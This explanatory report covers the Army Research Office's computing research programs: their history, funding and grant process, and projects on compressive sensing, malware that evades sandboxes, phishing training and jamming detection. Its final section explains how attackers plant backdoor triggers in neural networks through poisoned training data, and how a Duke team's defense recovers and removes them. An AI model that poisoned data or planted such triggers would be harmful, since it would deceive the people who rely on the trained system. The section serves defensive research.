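# The Army Research Office's Computing Sciences Division and Its Machine Learning Programs

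## How the Army Research Office chooses and pays for computing research

The Army Research Office (ARO) is the US Army's office for funding basic research outside the Army. It pays universities, nonprofit institutes and companies to do the work, mostly through grants. Basic research, which aims at knowledge rather than a product, is a Pentagon budget category with the code 6.1. Applied research, which is one step closer to a product, has the code 6.2.

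ARO's Computing Sciences Division, which had become a branch by 2021, funds computer science. In 2018 the division had four programs, according to the National Academies' *Computing Sciences Division*, a chapter in an outside review of ARO. Information Processing and Fusion covered sensing and data fusion, which combines data from different sensors and sources into one estimate of what is happening. Information Assurance covered ways to keep information, and the systems that carry it, authentic, secure and available under attack. Computational Architecture and Visualization covered computer hardware, algorithms for large data sets and the display of simulation results. ARO planned the fourth program, Intelligent Systems, for machine learning but had not yet appointed a program manager, the ARO scientist who sets a program's topics and recommends which proposals to fund.

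### From the Ordnance Corps to the Army Research Laboratory

ARO began in June 1951 as the Office of Ordnance Research, on the campus of Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. The Ordnance Corps, which supplied the Army's weapons, had done much of its research in its own arsenals until the Second World War, when mass production displaced that work. After the war, several senior officers wanted universities to take over the long-range research. The office started 88 projects in its first year.

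The Army opened a separate Army Research Office in Virginia in 1958. In 1961 the Army removed the Durham office from the Ordnance Corps and renamed it the Army Research Office–Durham. When the Virginia office closed in 1973, the Durham office became simply the Army Research Office (ARO). It moved to nearby Research Triangle Park in 1975 and is still there. In the second half of the 1980s, ARO had divisions for mathematics and electronics but still had none for computer science. In 1998 it joined the Army Research Laboratory, the Army's in-house research organization.

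ARO probably remains part of the Army Research Laboratory, although its official name has changed in a way that could suggest it has moved up a level and out of the laboratory. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army Research Office to launch academic initiative for sensitive, high-impact research* (2026), a May press office announcement of a program for sensitive university research, calls the organizer the "DEVCOM Army Research Office". DEVCOM is the Combat Capabilities Development Command, the laboratory's parent. A June 2026 version of the Army Research Laboratory's *Who We Are* page still lists ARO as one of the laboratory's three directorates. The new name also appears in the Army Research Office's *Historically Black Colleges and Universities (HBCUs) Centers of Excellence (COE) Research Program*, a 2026 call for proposals, but that competition runs under the laboratory's funding announcement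 and rules.

ARO, part of the Army Research Laboratory, funds outside scientists, while the laboratory's Army Research Directorate spends its money to advance work inside the laboratory. The laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research* (2022) estimates that ARO-funded results may take 20 to 30 years to reach a military system, while uses of the directorate's work are often 10 to 20 years away. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a separate Pentagon agency, typically sets a technical goal and pays teams to reach it within a few years. ARO instead keeps standing topics and waits for scientists to bring it ideas.

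The Army Research Office's *ARO BAA Amendment 10 NOV 2021* (2021) described the office's focus as exclusively basic research by outsiders. A year later, the laboratory's new announcement said ARO might also fund applied research, though basic research would remain its main focus.

### One grant, from announcement to report

A professor seeking ARO funding for computing research starts with the broad agency announcement, a standing public call for proposals that lists research interests. The current one opened on 21 November 2022 and runs to 20 November 2027. It covers both ARO and the Army Research Laboratory's in-house side, which used to issue separate announcements. The laboratory expects to make 2,000 awards under it, according to the federal grants website.

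The Army Research Laboratory lists its research topics on a separate website, where it can change them without amending the announcement. It therefore saves a copy of the site every day and holds each submission to the topics listed on the day it arrived. The laboratory treats the topics as suggestions, so a professor whose idea fits none of them can apply under a catch-all topic by tying the work to one of the laboratory's "competencies". In November 2026 it had eleven of these broad fields, including one for network, cyber and computational sciences.

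The laboratory strongly encourages applicants to discuss their idea with the topic's technical point of contact, who at ARO is ordinarily the program manager, before they submit anything. The two can also agree on a sensible budget.

If the idea still seems promising, the professor may first send a white paper, an optional short outline of the proposed research. The program manager reviews it, considers whether funding is available, and replies with either "encouraged to submit a proposal" or "not encouraged". The university, not the professor, is the formal applicant and can submit a full proposal on any day while the announcement is open.

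ARO then judges the proposal. For the 2026 centers competition, it set three criteria, in descending order of importance: scientific and technical merit, possible contribution to the Army's mission, and the qualifications of the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) and other key people. Putting the science ahead of the mission makes sense for an office with a horizon of 20 to 30 years, because nobody can say with much confidence what the Army of 2050 will need from a theorem about sensor data.

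After a proposal receives a good review, officials check that its costs are reasonable and that funds are available. The Army then carries out a research risk assessment, a security check that considers foreign connections. These connections have become a greater liability for universities. The Pentagon threatened 30 universities with the loss of federal money unless they re-examined their partnerships abroad, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). Even after the security check, only a contracting, grants or agreements officer, not the program manager, can commit the government to an award.

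The most common result is a single investigator award. Its standard budget runs for three years and supports one investigator with one or two graduate students or a postdoctoral researcher. Other awards suit other stages of an idea or a career:

- A short-term innovative research award tests a new concept. It pays at most $60,000, and the work must finish within nine months.
- An early career award pays up to $120,000 a year for three years. Applicants must be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents with fewer than five years in a tenure-track post.
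- A Presidential Early Career Award pays up to $200,000 a year for up to five years. Nobody can apply for one directly. Program managers nominate candidates from among the proposals and white papers they receive.

ARO also pays for instruments, conferences and student internships. Recipients must report on their work, and the laboratory caps the cost of preparing the report at $100 for the short-term awards.

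The program manager is involved in nearly every step of this process. According to the laboratory, this arrangement lets the Army move money into or out of a field quickly, and a manager who knows the field well can back an unusual idea before a committee would. But much of the selection also happens in conversations and short replies. An idea rejected in a phone call is not counted as a rejected proposal, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how selective ARO's ordinary grants are or what it has turned away.

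### Core funds and leveraged funds

Program managers draw on core funds from ARO's own research budget and on leveraged funds from other defense programs whose money ARO's managers direct or oversee. Those programs include the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Pentagon program of large team grants, and the federal programs that pay small businesses to do research.

In 2018 most of the Computing Sciences Division's funding was leveraged, meaning that it came from elsewhere. The National Academies put the division's total budget at $29 million for 188 projects, with $6.6 million in core funds and $22.4 million in leveraged funds. The reviewers gave separate budgets for two of the programs, and subtracting these from the total gives the remainder.

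| 2018 | Total | Core funds | Core share | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole division | $29 million | $6.6 million | 23% | 188 | $154,000 |
| Information Processing and Fusion | $9 million | $2.5 million | 28% | 75 | $120,000 |
| Computational Architecture and Visualization | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | 75% | 34 | $47,000 |
| Remainder | $18.4 million | $2.9 million | 16% | 79 | $233,000 |

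Information Processing and Fusion had about twice the core funds of Computational Architecture and Visualization, but nearly six times the total funds. Most of the gap was leveraged money, which came to $6.5 million for the first program and $0.4 million for the second. A manager's success in attracting money from other programs therefore affected the size of a field more than ARO's own allocation did. Information Assurance accounts for 52 of the 79 projects in the remainder, and probably for much of the $18.4 million.

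The averages are rough because ARO's awards range from nine-month trials to five-year team grants, and the $154,000 average is not typical of either. The $47,000 average for architecture and visualization is below the current maximum for a short-term award, which suggests that its list included some very small projects or some that were nearly over.

Leveraged money also comes with conditions. MURI pays only US universities, and the small business programs pay companies. A manager who wants to use either has to find a topic that suits both that program and the division. The reviewers counted the division's leverage as a strength, and it plainly did add to the volume of funding. But because of these conditions, the $29 million is a poor measure of what the division would have chosen to fund on its own, and the $6.6 million is a closer one.

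More recent figures cover particular programs, most of which ARO shares with the other services. The Defense University Research Instrumentation Program, for example, buys equipment for university laboratories. The Department of Defense awarded $43 million to 112 researchers through the program in fiscal 2025, and the Army Research Office (2026) advertised $28 million for fiscal 2027. ARO's 2026 competition for centers at historically Black and tribal colleges is much smaller, at about $1.29 million a year for three centers, and computing competes there with chemistry and materials science.

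### The MURI round of fiscal 2026

MURI is the largest of these shared programs for which there are recent numbers. It dates from 1985, and ARO runs it with the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Each service writes its own topics, and multidisciplinary teams compete for the grants. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025), the joint call for the fiscal 2026 round, a typical grant pays up to $1.5 million a year. That is nearly as much as the entire architecture and visualization program had in 2018.

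The competition is severe. Roughly 1 white paper in 23 led to an award in the round that the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced on 29 October 2026. *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reviewers started with 451 white papers, narrowed the field to 74 full proposals and chose 20 winning teams from 57 institutions. About one white paper in six led to a full proposal, and about one full proposal in four won.

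The program has shrunk since fiscal 2020. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* lists $185 million for 26 teams, and its *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards February 2021* (2021) lists $179 million for 25. The fiscal 2026 total of $150 million is 19 percent below the 2020 figure before adjusting for inflation, and $20 million below what the three services estimated when they opened the round. Fewer teams received awards in 2026 than in 2020, but the average five-year award rose slightly, from about $7.1 million to $7.5 million.

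MURI is also slow, which matters more in computing than in most sciences. The services published their topics in March 2025, accepted white papers until 2 May and full proposals until 5 September, and planned to start the grants on 1 May 2026. A five-year grant on that schedule would still be funding work in 2031 on a question that a program manager posed in early 2025.

ARO wrote eight of the 22 topics. Most were in physics, chemistry and biology, from the signals in fungal networks to new kinds of magnetism, but two concerned computing. "Ontology Engineering for Machine Learning in Open-ended Sensor, Model, User Systems" is about ontologies and their use in learning systems whose parts are not fixed in advance. An ontology is a formal scheme for the kinds of things in a domain and the relations among them. "Optimized Photonic Inference Systems" is about hardware. Photonic inference generally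 means running a trained model with light in place of some or all of the electronics. There were 20 awards for the 22 topics, so at least two topics across the three services had no winner.

The topics closest to the commercial AI of 2025 came from the Navy, which asked for research on evaluating and monitoring large generative models and on large brain-inspired neural models for robots. The Air Force had one topic on ethics and adaptive learning systems.

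## Sensing, secure software and computer architecture before 2017

The Computing Sciences Division had no machine learning program before 2017. ARO asked for research on learning during those years, but mostly as a tool for other jobs, such as recognizing targets in images or detecting attacks on a network.

### From five programs to three

The Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for Contracts, Grants, Cooperative Agreements, and Other Transactions* (2004) presents computing research as a partial substitute for armor. The Army was planning a lighter force that it could send anywhere in the world without the delay of moving 70-ton tanks. Lighter vehicles give crews less protection, so crews would have to know where the enemy was and act first. ARO listed five computing programs that would help: wireless networks, information processing and fusion, control systems, software and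 knowledge-based systems, and information assurance.

The Army Research Office's *Research Programs from BAA*, an archived web page that ARO last reviewed in January 2015, lists only three programs: Computational Architectures and Visualization, Information Processing and Fusion, and Information and Software Assurance. The page was probably out of date by then and described an earlier stage of the programs than ARO's *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic and Applied Scientific Research* (2012), which ARO revised before it ended in March 2017. Parts of the page's security section repeat the 2004 text almost word for word, including a passage on helping commanders manage "communities of interest" on a network, which the 2012 announcement does not include.

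Computational Architectures and Visualization dealt with data that the Army could generate far faster than it could manage, process or display. Chip makers were also moving to processors with several cores, which forced programmers to split their work into parallel pieces. On the web page, ARO asked for hardware and software designs, better scheduling, and faster algorithms for drawing very large data sets. In the 2012 announcement, it said it expected traditional models of computation to stop applying to future machines, and it also asked for new theories and ways of deciding which computations suited which hardware, including quantum computers.

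Information Processing and Fusion addressed the same surplus of data but focused on operators and commanders, who were receiving more information than they could absorb. ARO wanted algorithms that would find and follow targets in video, especially in cities, and combine cameras with other sensors. It also supported research on brain-computer interfaces. By the 2012 announcement, ARO was also asking for mathematical guarantees of how well such algorithms would perform, and for systems that could take a question and a required level of confidence, then direct their own sensors until they reached that level.

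Information and Software Assurance had to protect information on networks of soldiers, vehicles and unattended sensors, any of which the enemy might capture. ARO asked for networks that could detect intrusions, repair themselves and run on little power. The 2012 announcement adds research on malicious circuits hidden in chips and on "moving target" defense, which keeps changing a system so that attackers cannot plan against it. ARO also wanted a way to measure a complex system's trustworthiness as a single number, which was ambitious because trustworthiness depends partly on who is attacking the system.

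The 2012 announcement includes a fourth program, Social Informatics, for measuring and modeling behavior on social media. ARO described social media as an "open-world" setting, a term it later used for machine learning. In 2012 it asked whether ordinary probability theory could represent uncertainty where researchers understood the setting poorly and people often lied.

### Learning under other names

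In 2004 ARO mentioned machine learning twice in its computing section, both times in a list under software and knowledge-based systems. Its control program had a thrust (a named line of research within a program) called Intelligent Systems, which was mainly about controllers that could choose goals, switch modes and assist human operators. ARO listed neural networks under information processing, as one possible way to build a signal processor.

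The software and knowledge-based systems program, the only one in the division whose description had named machine learning, then disappeared from the division's list. Neither the web page nor the computing section of the 2012 announcement contains the phrase "machine learning" or mentions neural networks, which were then starting to transform image recognition. Other ARO divisions may have funded such work.

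The remaining programs still sought research on learning. On the web page, ARO asked for "cognitive learning-based approaches" to identify unknown attacks immediately and work out a response. Most security software of the time relied on signatures, which are stored patterns from known attacks, and a new attack has no signature. In the 2012 announcement, ARO asked for a "learning theory" specific to remote sensing and for image systems that would improve with user feedback.

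The Army's shortage of training data may help explain why ARO did not simply ask for larger learning systems. In 2004 it noted that target recognition software might have to identify thousands of types of target, many with little training data and some never seen before. It wanted software that could build a model of a new target as the data came in. In the 2012 announcement, ARO still asked for ways to detect rare events without extensive training data. The neural networks that succeeded in the following years generally needed large sets of labeled examples.

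By 2018 the division was nevertheless supporting at least one deep learning project, through its security program. The company Intelligent Automation developed DeepRadio, a radio that uses deep neural networks to recognize interference and adapt to it. According to the National Academies, it detected potential jammers with a success rate above 85 percent in a field test at Fort Dix, where it learned the behavior of a jammer that transmitted intermittently. The figure is hard to judge because the Academies gave no false alarm rate, and a detector that raises alarms often enough will catch most jammers.

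### Compressive sensing at Rice

Compressive sensing reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than normally required. According to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Compressed Sensing*, an ordinary digital camera records a full image and then discards most of the data when it compresses the image into a JPEG file. Compressive sensing tries to avoid collecting that data in the first place.

Suppose the unknown signal x is a list of n numbers and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. The measurements form a shorter list, y = Ax, where the matrix A holds the weights. Because y is shorter than x, infinitely many signals usually fit the measurements. But if x is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, choosing the fitting signal whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values often recovers x exactly.

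Take a signal with three entries, (0, 0, 3), and two measurements. The first adds entries one and three, and the second adds entries two and three. Both measurements equal 3. These are some of the signals that fit:

| Candidate signal | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 6 | 18 |

Every signal that fits has the form (3 − t, 3 − t, t), so the sum of absolute values is 2\|3 − t\| + \|t\|. This is smallest at t = 3, which gives the correct answer, (0, 0, 3). Minimizing the sum of squares, a more traditional method, gives (1, 1, 2), which spreads the signal over all three entries.

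With these two measurements, the method recovers any signal that has a single nonzero entry. It fails if the true signal is (3, 3, 0), because that signal produces the same measurements as (0, 0, 3), which the method returns instead. Compressive sensing therefore requires the signal to be sparse enough for the measurements available. Most images are not sparse, but many become nearly sparse after a mathematical transformation, so the method can work on them too.

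This is useful in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. The National Academies reported that ARO-sponsored research at Rice University had led to technology that cut image acquisition from 4 minutes to 16 seconds, a factor of 15. Siemens licensed the technology from Rice. Donoho (2017), a briefing by a Stanford statistician who helped found the field, reports similar speedups of 8 to 16 times in important uses of two new MRI devices that US regulators approved that year. One was a Siemens product for making movies of the heart.

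ARO deserves some of the credit, but probably less than half. Donoho and, separately, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao developed much of the founding theory outside Rice. Donoho's briefing credits federally funded mathematics in general. Rice's best-known contribution was a camera with a single light detector. India Education Diary's *Rice University honors Kevin Kelly and Richard Baraniuk* identifies it as the technology that Siemens licensed in 2017. Siemens then had to turn the idea into a medical product.

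The National Academies' full review, *Assessment of the Information Sciences Directorate at the Army Research Office*, also reported that ConocoPhillips, an energy company, had saved several hundred million dollars by using Rice's techniques in seismic surveys for oil. That would be many times the division's whole 2018 budget, but the review cited no source for the figure. The Army Research Laboratory, ARO's parent, paid for the review, which is another reason to want a second source.

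### Running malware on real hardware

Security companies often study a suspicious program by running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can watch closely and reset afterward. Malware authors know this, and their programs can check for files or background processes from known analysis tools, or for small differences in timing and processor behavior that reveal a simulation. If the malware finds any, it may quit or wait so that it appears harmless to the analyst.

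In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, addressed this problem by running malware on real computers with no virtual machine. The malware would have detected monitoring software on those computers, so the team observed them from outside by comparing each disk before and after the run and recording the network traffic. The small program that launched the malware deleted itself, and the team restored a clean disk before testing the next sample.

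They also ran each sample on three analysis systems that used different kinds of simulation or virtualization. If the malware attacked the real computer but did little on the others, it was probably hiding. Malware's behavior can also vary for other reasons, for instance because it gives a file a random name. The team therefore compared behavior in layers, so that a random name would change one layer but leave much of the rest intact. The layers were the kinds of object the malware affected (such as files or network connections), the particular objects, the operations on them and the details of those operations.

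For each simulated system, this comparison gave a distance from the behavior on real hardware, where 0 meant no difference and 1 meant the greatest possible difference. With three distances, d₁, d₂ and d₃, the overall score was

D = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 3).

The team called a sample evasive if D exceeded 0.84. They chose this threshold using 111 samples they had confirmed by hand as evasive and 119 they had confirmed as not evasive. At 0.84, the method raised no false alarms but caught only about 40 percent of the evasive samples, partly because the formula gives a score of about 0.82, below the threshold, to a sample that hides completely from two systems but behaves normally on the third.

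Kirat and colleagues then tested 110,005 recent samples and flagged 5,835 of them, about 5 percent, as evasive. The clearest cases were 2,530 samples that made lasting changes on real hardware but not on any of the three simulated systems. The 5 percent figure is a poor estimate of how common evasion was because the team had selected samples that looked interesting, had no confirmed labels for the large set, and used a threshold that missed most evasive samples in the smaller test. Malware could also still evade detection by waiting longer than the test lasted, or by doing nothing until it detected a real person using the computer.

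ARO has a stronger claim to credit here than in the Rice case because the team acknowledged two sponsors, ARO and the Office of Naval Research, and the research led directly to a working system. ARO calls it a "transition" when a result passes to someone who can use it. The term can cover modest outcomes, since ARO's managers also count follow-on research funding from another government agency, according to the National Academies. In this case, an Air Force cyber unit in San Antonio received the malware analysis system for field testing and use. The Academies did not report how well it performed.

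### Anti-phishing training and Wombat

Phishing attacks target people instead of software, usually with an email that tricks them into opening a link or giving away a password. At Carnegie Mellon University, Kumaraguru (2009) developed *PhishGuru*, a training system that sent people fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicked on the link immediately saw a short lesson, often a comic strip, on how to recognize the next one. Kumaraguru reasoned that few people seek out security advice, but someone who has just fallen for a trick has a reason to read it.

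The CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory (2009), the university group that did the research, reported that people who received this training made better decisions in laboratory tests than people who received ordinary security notices. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru, Sheng and colleagues, 2008) describes a later trial with employees of a Portuguese company. Trained employees did significantly better two days later, and the researchers found no significant change between the second day and the seventh. They took this as a sign that people had remembered the lesson, although failing to find a decline is weaker evidence than showing there was none.

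The main field study, *School of Phish*, followed 515 people for 28 days. The training still had an effect at the end, and a second lesson made people less likely to give information to phishing sites. The training did not make people less willing to click on links in legitimate emails. This matters because people who refused to open any links would avoid phishing attacks but struggle to do their jobs.

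Wombat Security, a company that grew out of the Carnegie Mellon research, turned PhishGuru into a commercial service. By March 2010 it was selling an automated version that let employers send fake phishing emails to their staff, according to Wombat Security Technologies' *Wombat's PhishGuru Expands Anti-Phishing Training* (2010). The National Academies reported that ARO had also given the company "critical support" early on, and that Wombat sold for $225 million in 2018. The Academies presented the sale as proof of the "huge impact" of ARO-funded research.

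The sale price is a poor measure of that impact. ARO shared the cost of Kumaraguru's research with the National Science Foundation, a Portuguese science foundation and Carnegie Mellon's CyLab, and Wombat then spent years building a business. ARO's early support may have been important, perhaps even decisive, but the price doesn't show how the company would have fared without it.

The price also shows that employers wanted to buy the training, but it doesn't show that the training protected them. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports disappointing results from a large 2025 study. Two of the researchers, Dameff and Mirian, recommended investing in technical defenses such as email filters and password managers. They also called for further research on whether interactive lessons work for most people, or only appear to because the people who complete them were already more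 careful.

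## The start of a machine learning program, 2017 to 2020

ARO created a machine learning program, Intelligent Systems, in a funding announcement opened in April 2017, but outside reviewers found in August 2018 that it still had no program manager. The earliest grant clearly linked to the program went to a Duke University team in about 2019. By then the division's older programs were already funding deep learning, so the research was probably delayed less than the program was.

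### What ARO asked for in 2017

In describing the new program, the Army Research Office named two successes of artificial intelligence: IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. ARO nevertheless called machine learning "quite fragile to changing environment or context".

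Chess and Go have fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Soldiers and robots have neither advantage, which helps explain the complaint. Deep Blue was also an odd example for a program about learning, because it relied mainly on fast search and on expert knowledge that its programmers had built in, whereas AlphaGo learned much of its play with neural networks.

ARO wanted a theory of machine learning that would deal with four problems:

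- Data can have a great many dimensions. If ten examples cover the range of one measurement, it takes 100 to cover every combination of two measurements and 10 billion to cover every combination of ten. A gray image of only 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 measurements.
- Data can change over time. A system that learned to recognize trucks in summer may fail when snow covers both the trucks and the road.
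- Sensors make mistakes. Mud on a camera lens can hide part of a vehicle, and a faulty range finder can put it in the wrong place.
- Enemies can supply malicious input. They might paint a pattern on a truck that makes the system label it a bus, or slip false examples into the training data.

The program's second thrust was about decisions. ARO noted that existing systems did specific tasks and often could not adapt when conditions changed. It wanted systems that could combine learning, reasoning and action, for uses ranging from ground robots and drones to software for commanders. One manager was responsible for both thrusts, which together covered a large part of artificial intelligence.

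Cliff Wang was the contact for Intelligent Systems, and he also ran the security program and led the division. In the security program, ARO sought moving target defenses, as it had in 2012, and research on cyber deception, in which defenders use fake files or computers to mislead attackers and study how they think. Wang's background in security may help explain why ARO included malicious input among the basic problems of learning.

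### The National Academies review

A National Academies panel met at ARO's headquarters on 7–9 August 2018 to review its Information Sciences Directorate, which included computing, mathematics and network science. ARO set the criteria and supplied material on a limited number of projects. The panel reviewed the three active computing programs and heard a plan for Intelligent Systems.

Information Assurance received the best review. The National Academies called its projects, scientists and results "exceptional" and gave much of the credit to the manager's skill and long service. The panel suggested that ARO write down how the program worked so that other managers could copy it. The panel's criticisms were milder. It wanted some riskier projects and could not always see how the program's achievements related to its strategy.

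The panel also praised the research in Information Processing and Fusion, but struggled to understand why the program had chosen its topics. It could not see the value of a large team project on "Information Noncommutativity", and it complained of equations and graphics from which the reviewers learned nothing new. The criticism was partly about the presentations, but a manager who cannot explain a choice of topic to experts may also have trouble defending it inside the Army.

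Computational Architecture and Visualization did worst in the panel's review. The panel found the recent architecture projects too short-term and thought large companies were probably doing similar work on a much larger scale. It cited software for passing messages between processors and methods for scheduling work on graphics chips. Energy efficiency was one of the program's three stated objectives, but only about two of its 34 projects appeared to have it as a design goal. The panel recommended research on special-purpose processors, including machine learning accelerators such as Google's tensor processing unit. It also noted that a very large share of recent grants had gone to institutions in North Carolina, ARO's home state.

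The panel considered Intelligent Systems a major opportunity and urged ARO to start it as soon as possible, with an interim manager if necessary. It recognized that competition for machine learning experts was fierce, and suggested that ARO look for someone who would grow into the job or adjust the program's focus to make the job more attractive. The panel also thought some fusion projects could move to the new program to give it a faster start.

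The vacancy mattered more at ARO than it might have elsewhere because ARO's managers have a large role in finding scientists and shaping their ideas. The panel described this relationship as almost a collaboration. It considered the system effective but warned that managers could miss promising approaches outside their own experience, and it recommended faster turnover among the scientists they funded.

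The review is better evidence of the division's weaknesses than of its strengths. ARO had an incentive to show its best projects, so any problems the panel still saw were probably real. The praise is harder to check. For example, the panel called the number of Information Assurance publications exceptional for a program of that size, but gave no count or comparison in its chapter on the division. The panel also found that the directorate had no clear and consistent measures of success, including rules for what counted as a publication or how to count a student supported by several programs.

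The panel qualified its criticism of the architecture program, noting that the titles of some projects it had not reviewed suggested more ambitious research. One example was work on approximate computing, which saves time or energy by accepting small errors. The National Academies' *2018-2020 Assessment of the Army Research Office* (2021) repeats the overall verdict on the division, but it compiles earlier reviews and includes no new review of computing.

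### Machine learning in the older programs

All three active programs were using machine learning by 2018. In its review of that fiscal year, the Army Research Office (2019) described an architecture and visualization project at the University of North Carolina that used a neural network to help simulate how sound travels through a real room. The fusion and security programs had projects closer to the aims of Intelligent Systems.

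One of these, MetaReg, dealt with changing data. Rama Chellappa's group at the University of Maryland developed it in a MURI project that began in 2017. A neural network that learns to tell positive from negative reviews of kitchen appliances may do badly on reviews of jewelry, because customers describe the two differently. MetaReg uses several categories to learn a penalty that favors networks whose skill carries over from one category to another, then trains the final network with that penalty. The group tested the method on Amazon reviews and on recognizing objects in photos, art, cartoons and sketches. ARO reported better results on unfamiliar categories but did not say how much better. Jewelry reviews are also an easy test for a method that ARO hoped would help with "unexpected battlefield conditions".

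The security program supported research at Dartmouth College on Android banking Trojans, programs that steal a user's bank login. V.S. Subrahmanian and colleagues identified the software packages each app called, scored each package by how suspicious it was, and fed the scores to standard machine learning models. The system found one malicious program that none of the 63 antivirus engines on the website VirusTotal had flagged, and Google's antivirus team confirmed the finding.

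ARO advertised the Dartmouth system as having "99% detection accuracy", which is misleading. The figure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the system will rate a randomly chosen Trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless app, not the share of Trojans it catches. The reported false alarm rate, 0.3 percent, is more informative. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag 300 of 100,000 harmless apps. If there were also 100 Trojans and the system caught them all, three out of four alarms would still be false.

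DeepRadio, the radio that uses neural networks to cope with jamming, came from the same program. Since 2013, ARO had been funding research on wireless attacks so brief and weak that users see only delays and lost data, and may not realize they are being attacked. Wang started a small business project to identify such attacks by machine learning, and Intelligent Automation won the project's second phase in 2017. The company built a device with a small processor, a reconfigurable chip and a radio whose transmissions could be changed by software, so the neural network could run on the device itself.

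Unlike the National Academies, ARO said DeepRadio's figure of more than 85 percent was for predicting when one intermittent jammer was about to transmit, not for detecting jammers. ARO's account is more likely to be right because ARO also explained that the radio used the prediction to stop sending data until it predicted a clear channel. Predicting a jammer's transmission is also harder than detecting one that has already started.

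But even ARO's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the jammer transmitted. An accuracy of 85 percent would be good if the jammer was active half the time, but if it was active 15 percent of the time, a radio could match that accuracy by always predicting silence, which would give it no protection. Like the Academies, ARO gave no false alarm rate, which matters because a false alarm stops a radio from transmitting when it could have.

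In a test during a 2018 Army exercise at Fort Dix, DeepRadio ran outside the laboratory alongside military and commercial radios, and ARO reported that it reduced data loss on jammed channels. The test didn't show how DeepRadio would perform against a jammer that changed its behavior in response, which a capable enemy would probably try.

### Backdoors in trained networks

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a neural network. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small sticker, adds it to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The network learns to classify ordinary images correctly but to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. FedScoop's *Army looks to block data ‘poisoning’ in facial recognition, AI* describes how New York University researchers trained a car's neural network to mistake a stop sign with a yellow Post-it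 note on it for a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger.

One earlier defense, Neural Cleanse, searches for a pattern that makes the trained network give the same answer for almost any image. The defender then adds this pattern to some images, keeps their correct labels and retrains the network to ignore the pattern.

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, found a reason this defense is unreliable. A network that learns one trigger also responds to a range of other patterns, some of which work better than the original. When the trigger was a small checkerboard, for example, the network also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped. A search may find any of these patterns, and retraining the network to ignore that one may leave others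 working.

The Duke team therefore tried to recover the whole range of working triggers. This is difficult because the defender has no examples of triggers to learn from and can only try a pattern on the network and see what happens. The team trained a second neural network, a generator G, to turn random numbers z into patterns. The training minimized

L = max(0, β − F(G(z))) − αH.

Here F is the network's average score for the attacker's chosen class when the pattern is present, from 0 to 1. The first term penalizes the generator if that score is below a threshold, β. H is an estimate of how varied the patterns are, and α sets its weight. The generator therefore learns to produce patterns that work but are as varied as possible. Raising the threshold gives a narrower range of stronger patterns. Several generators with different thresholds can together approximate the full range.

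To use this as a defense, the team first ran the search for every class. A class with a very effective trigger was probably the attacker's target. The team then retrained the network on images with many different generated triggers and the correct labels.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes. The triggers were three-by-three squares of pixels, with each pixel either black or white. There are 512 such patterns, and the team tested the 51 that remain after removing rotations, mirror images and color inversions of the others. Before the team applied the defense, the triggers worked 98.7 percent of the time on average.

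| Defense | Lowest attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Retraining on one recovered trigger | 2.4% | 51.4% |
| Retraining on a range of triggers (β = 0.9) | 1.2% | 5.9% |

Using a range of triggers helped most in the worst case. With a single recovered trigger, the defense sometimes worked well but sometimes left a backdoor that still succeeded half the time. With the range, attacks succeeded 3.4 percent of the time on average, close to the 2.4 percent the team achieved by retraining on the attacker's actual trigger, which a real defender would not have. The defense did not hurt the network's performance on ordinary images. The search also clearly identified the target class, since triggers for the true target worked more than 94.3 percent of the time on average and triggers for other classes less than 5.8 percent.

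These conditions favored the defender, who knew the trigger's size and shape and had 8,000 clean images. The generator had to produce only 27 numbers, the color values of nine pixels. A patch of 30 by 30 pixels would require 2,700. Qiao and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only triggers of fixed shape and size, and suggested ways to extend the method.

One of ARO's short-term innovative research grants paid for the team's software, which won first prize in the defense category of a 2019 competition, according to the U.S. Army's *Software detects backdoor attacks on facial recognition* (2020). The Army did not mention the paper, but all three people who wrote it were on the team, so ARO probably supported at least part of the same line of research. Teams in the competition had to find triggers in a face recognition data set with ten images of each of 1,284 people, but they did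 not have to remove the backdoors.

MaryAnne Fields, ARO's program manager for intelligent systems, told FedScoop that the Duke solution was "very scalable". But Helen Li, who led the project with Yiran Chen, said the search became "exponentially" more complex as image quality improved. The published tests used tiny images and triggers, so they support Li's caution more than Fields's claim.

Fields also pointed out that a network can acquire a backdoor by accident. If a man named Frank wears a hat in every training photo, the network may label any man in a hat as Frank, or fail to recognize Frank without one. More photos would reduce this risk, but a larger collection gives an enemy more chances to insert poisoned images.

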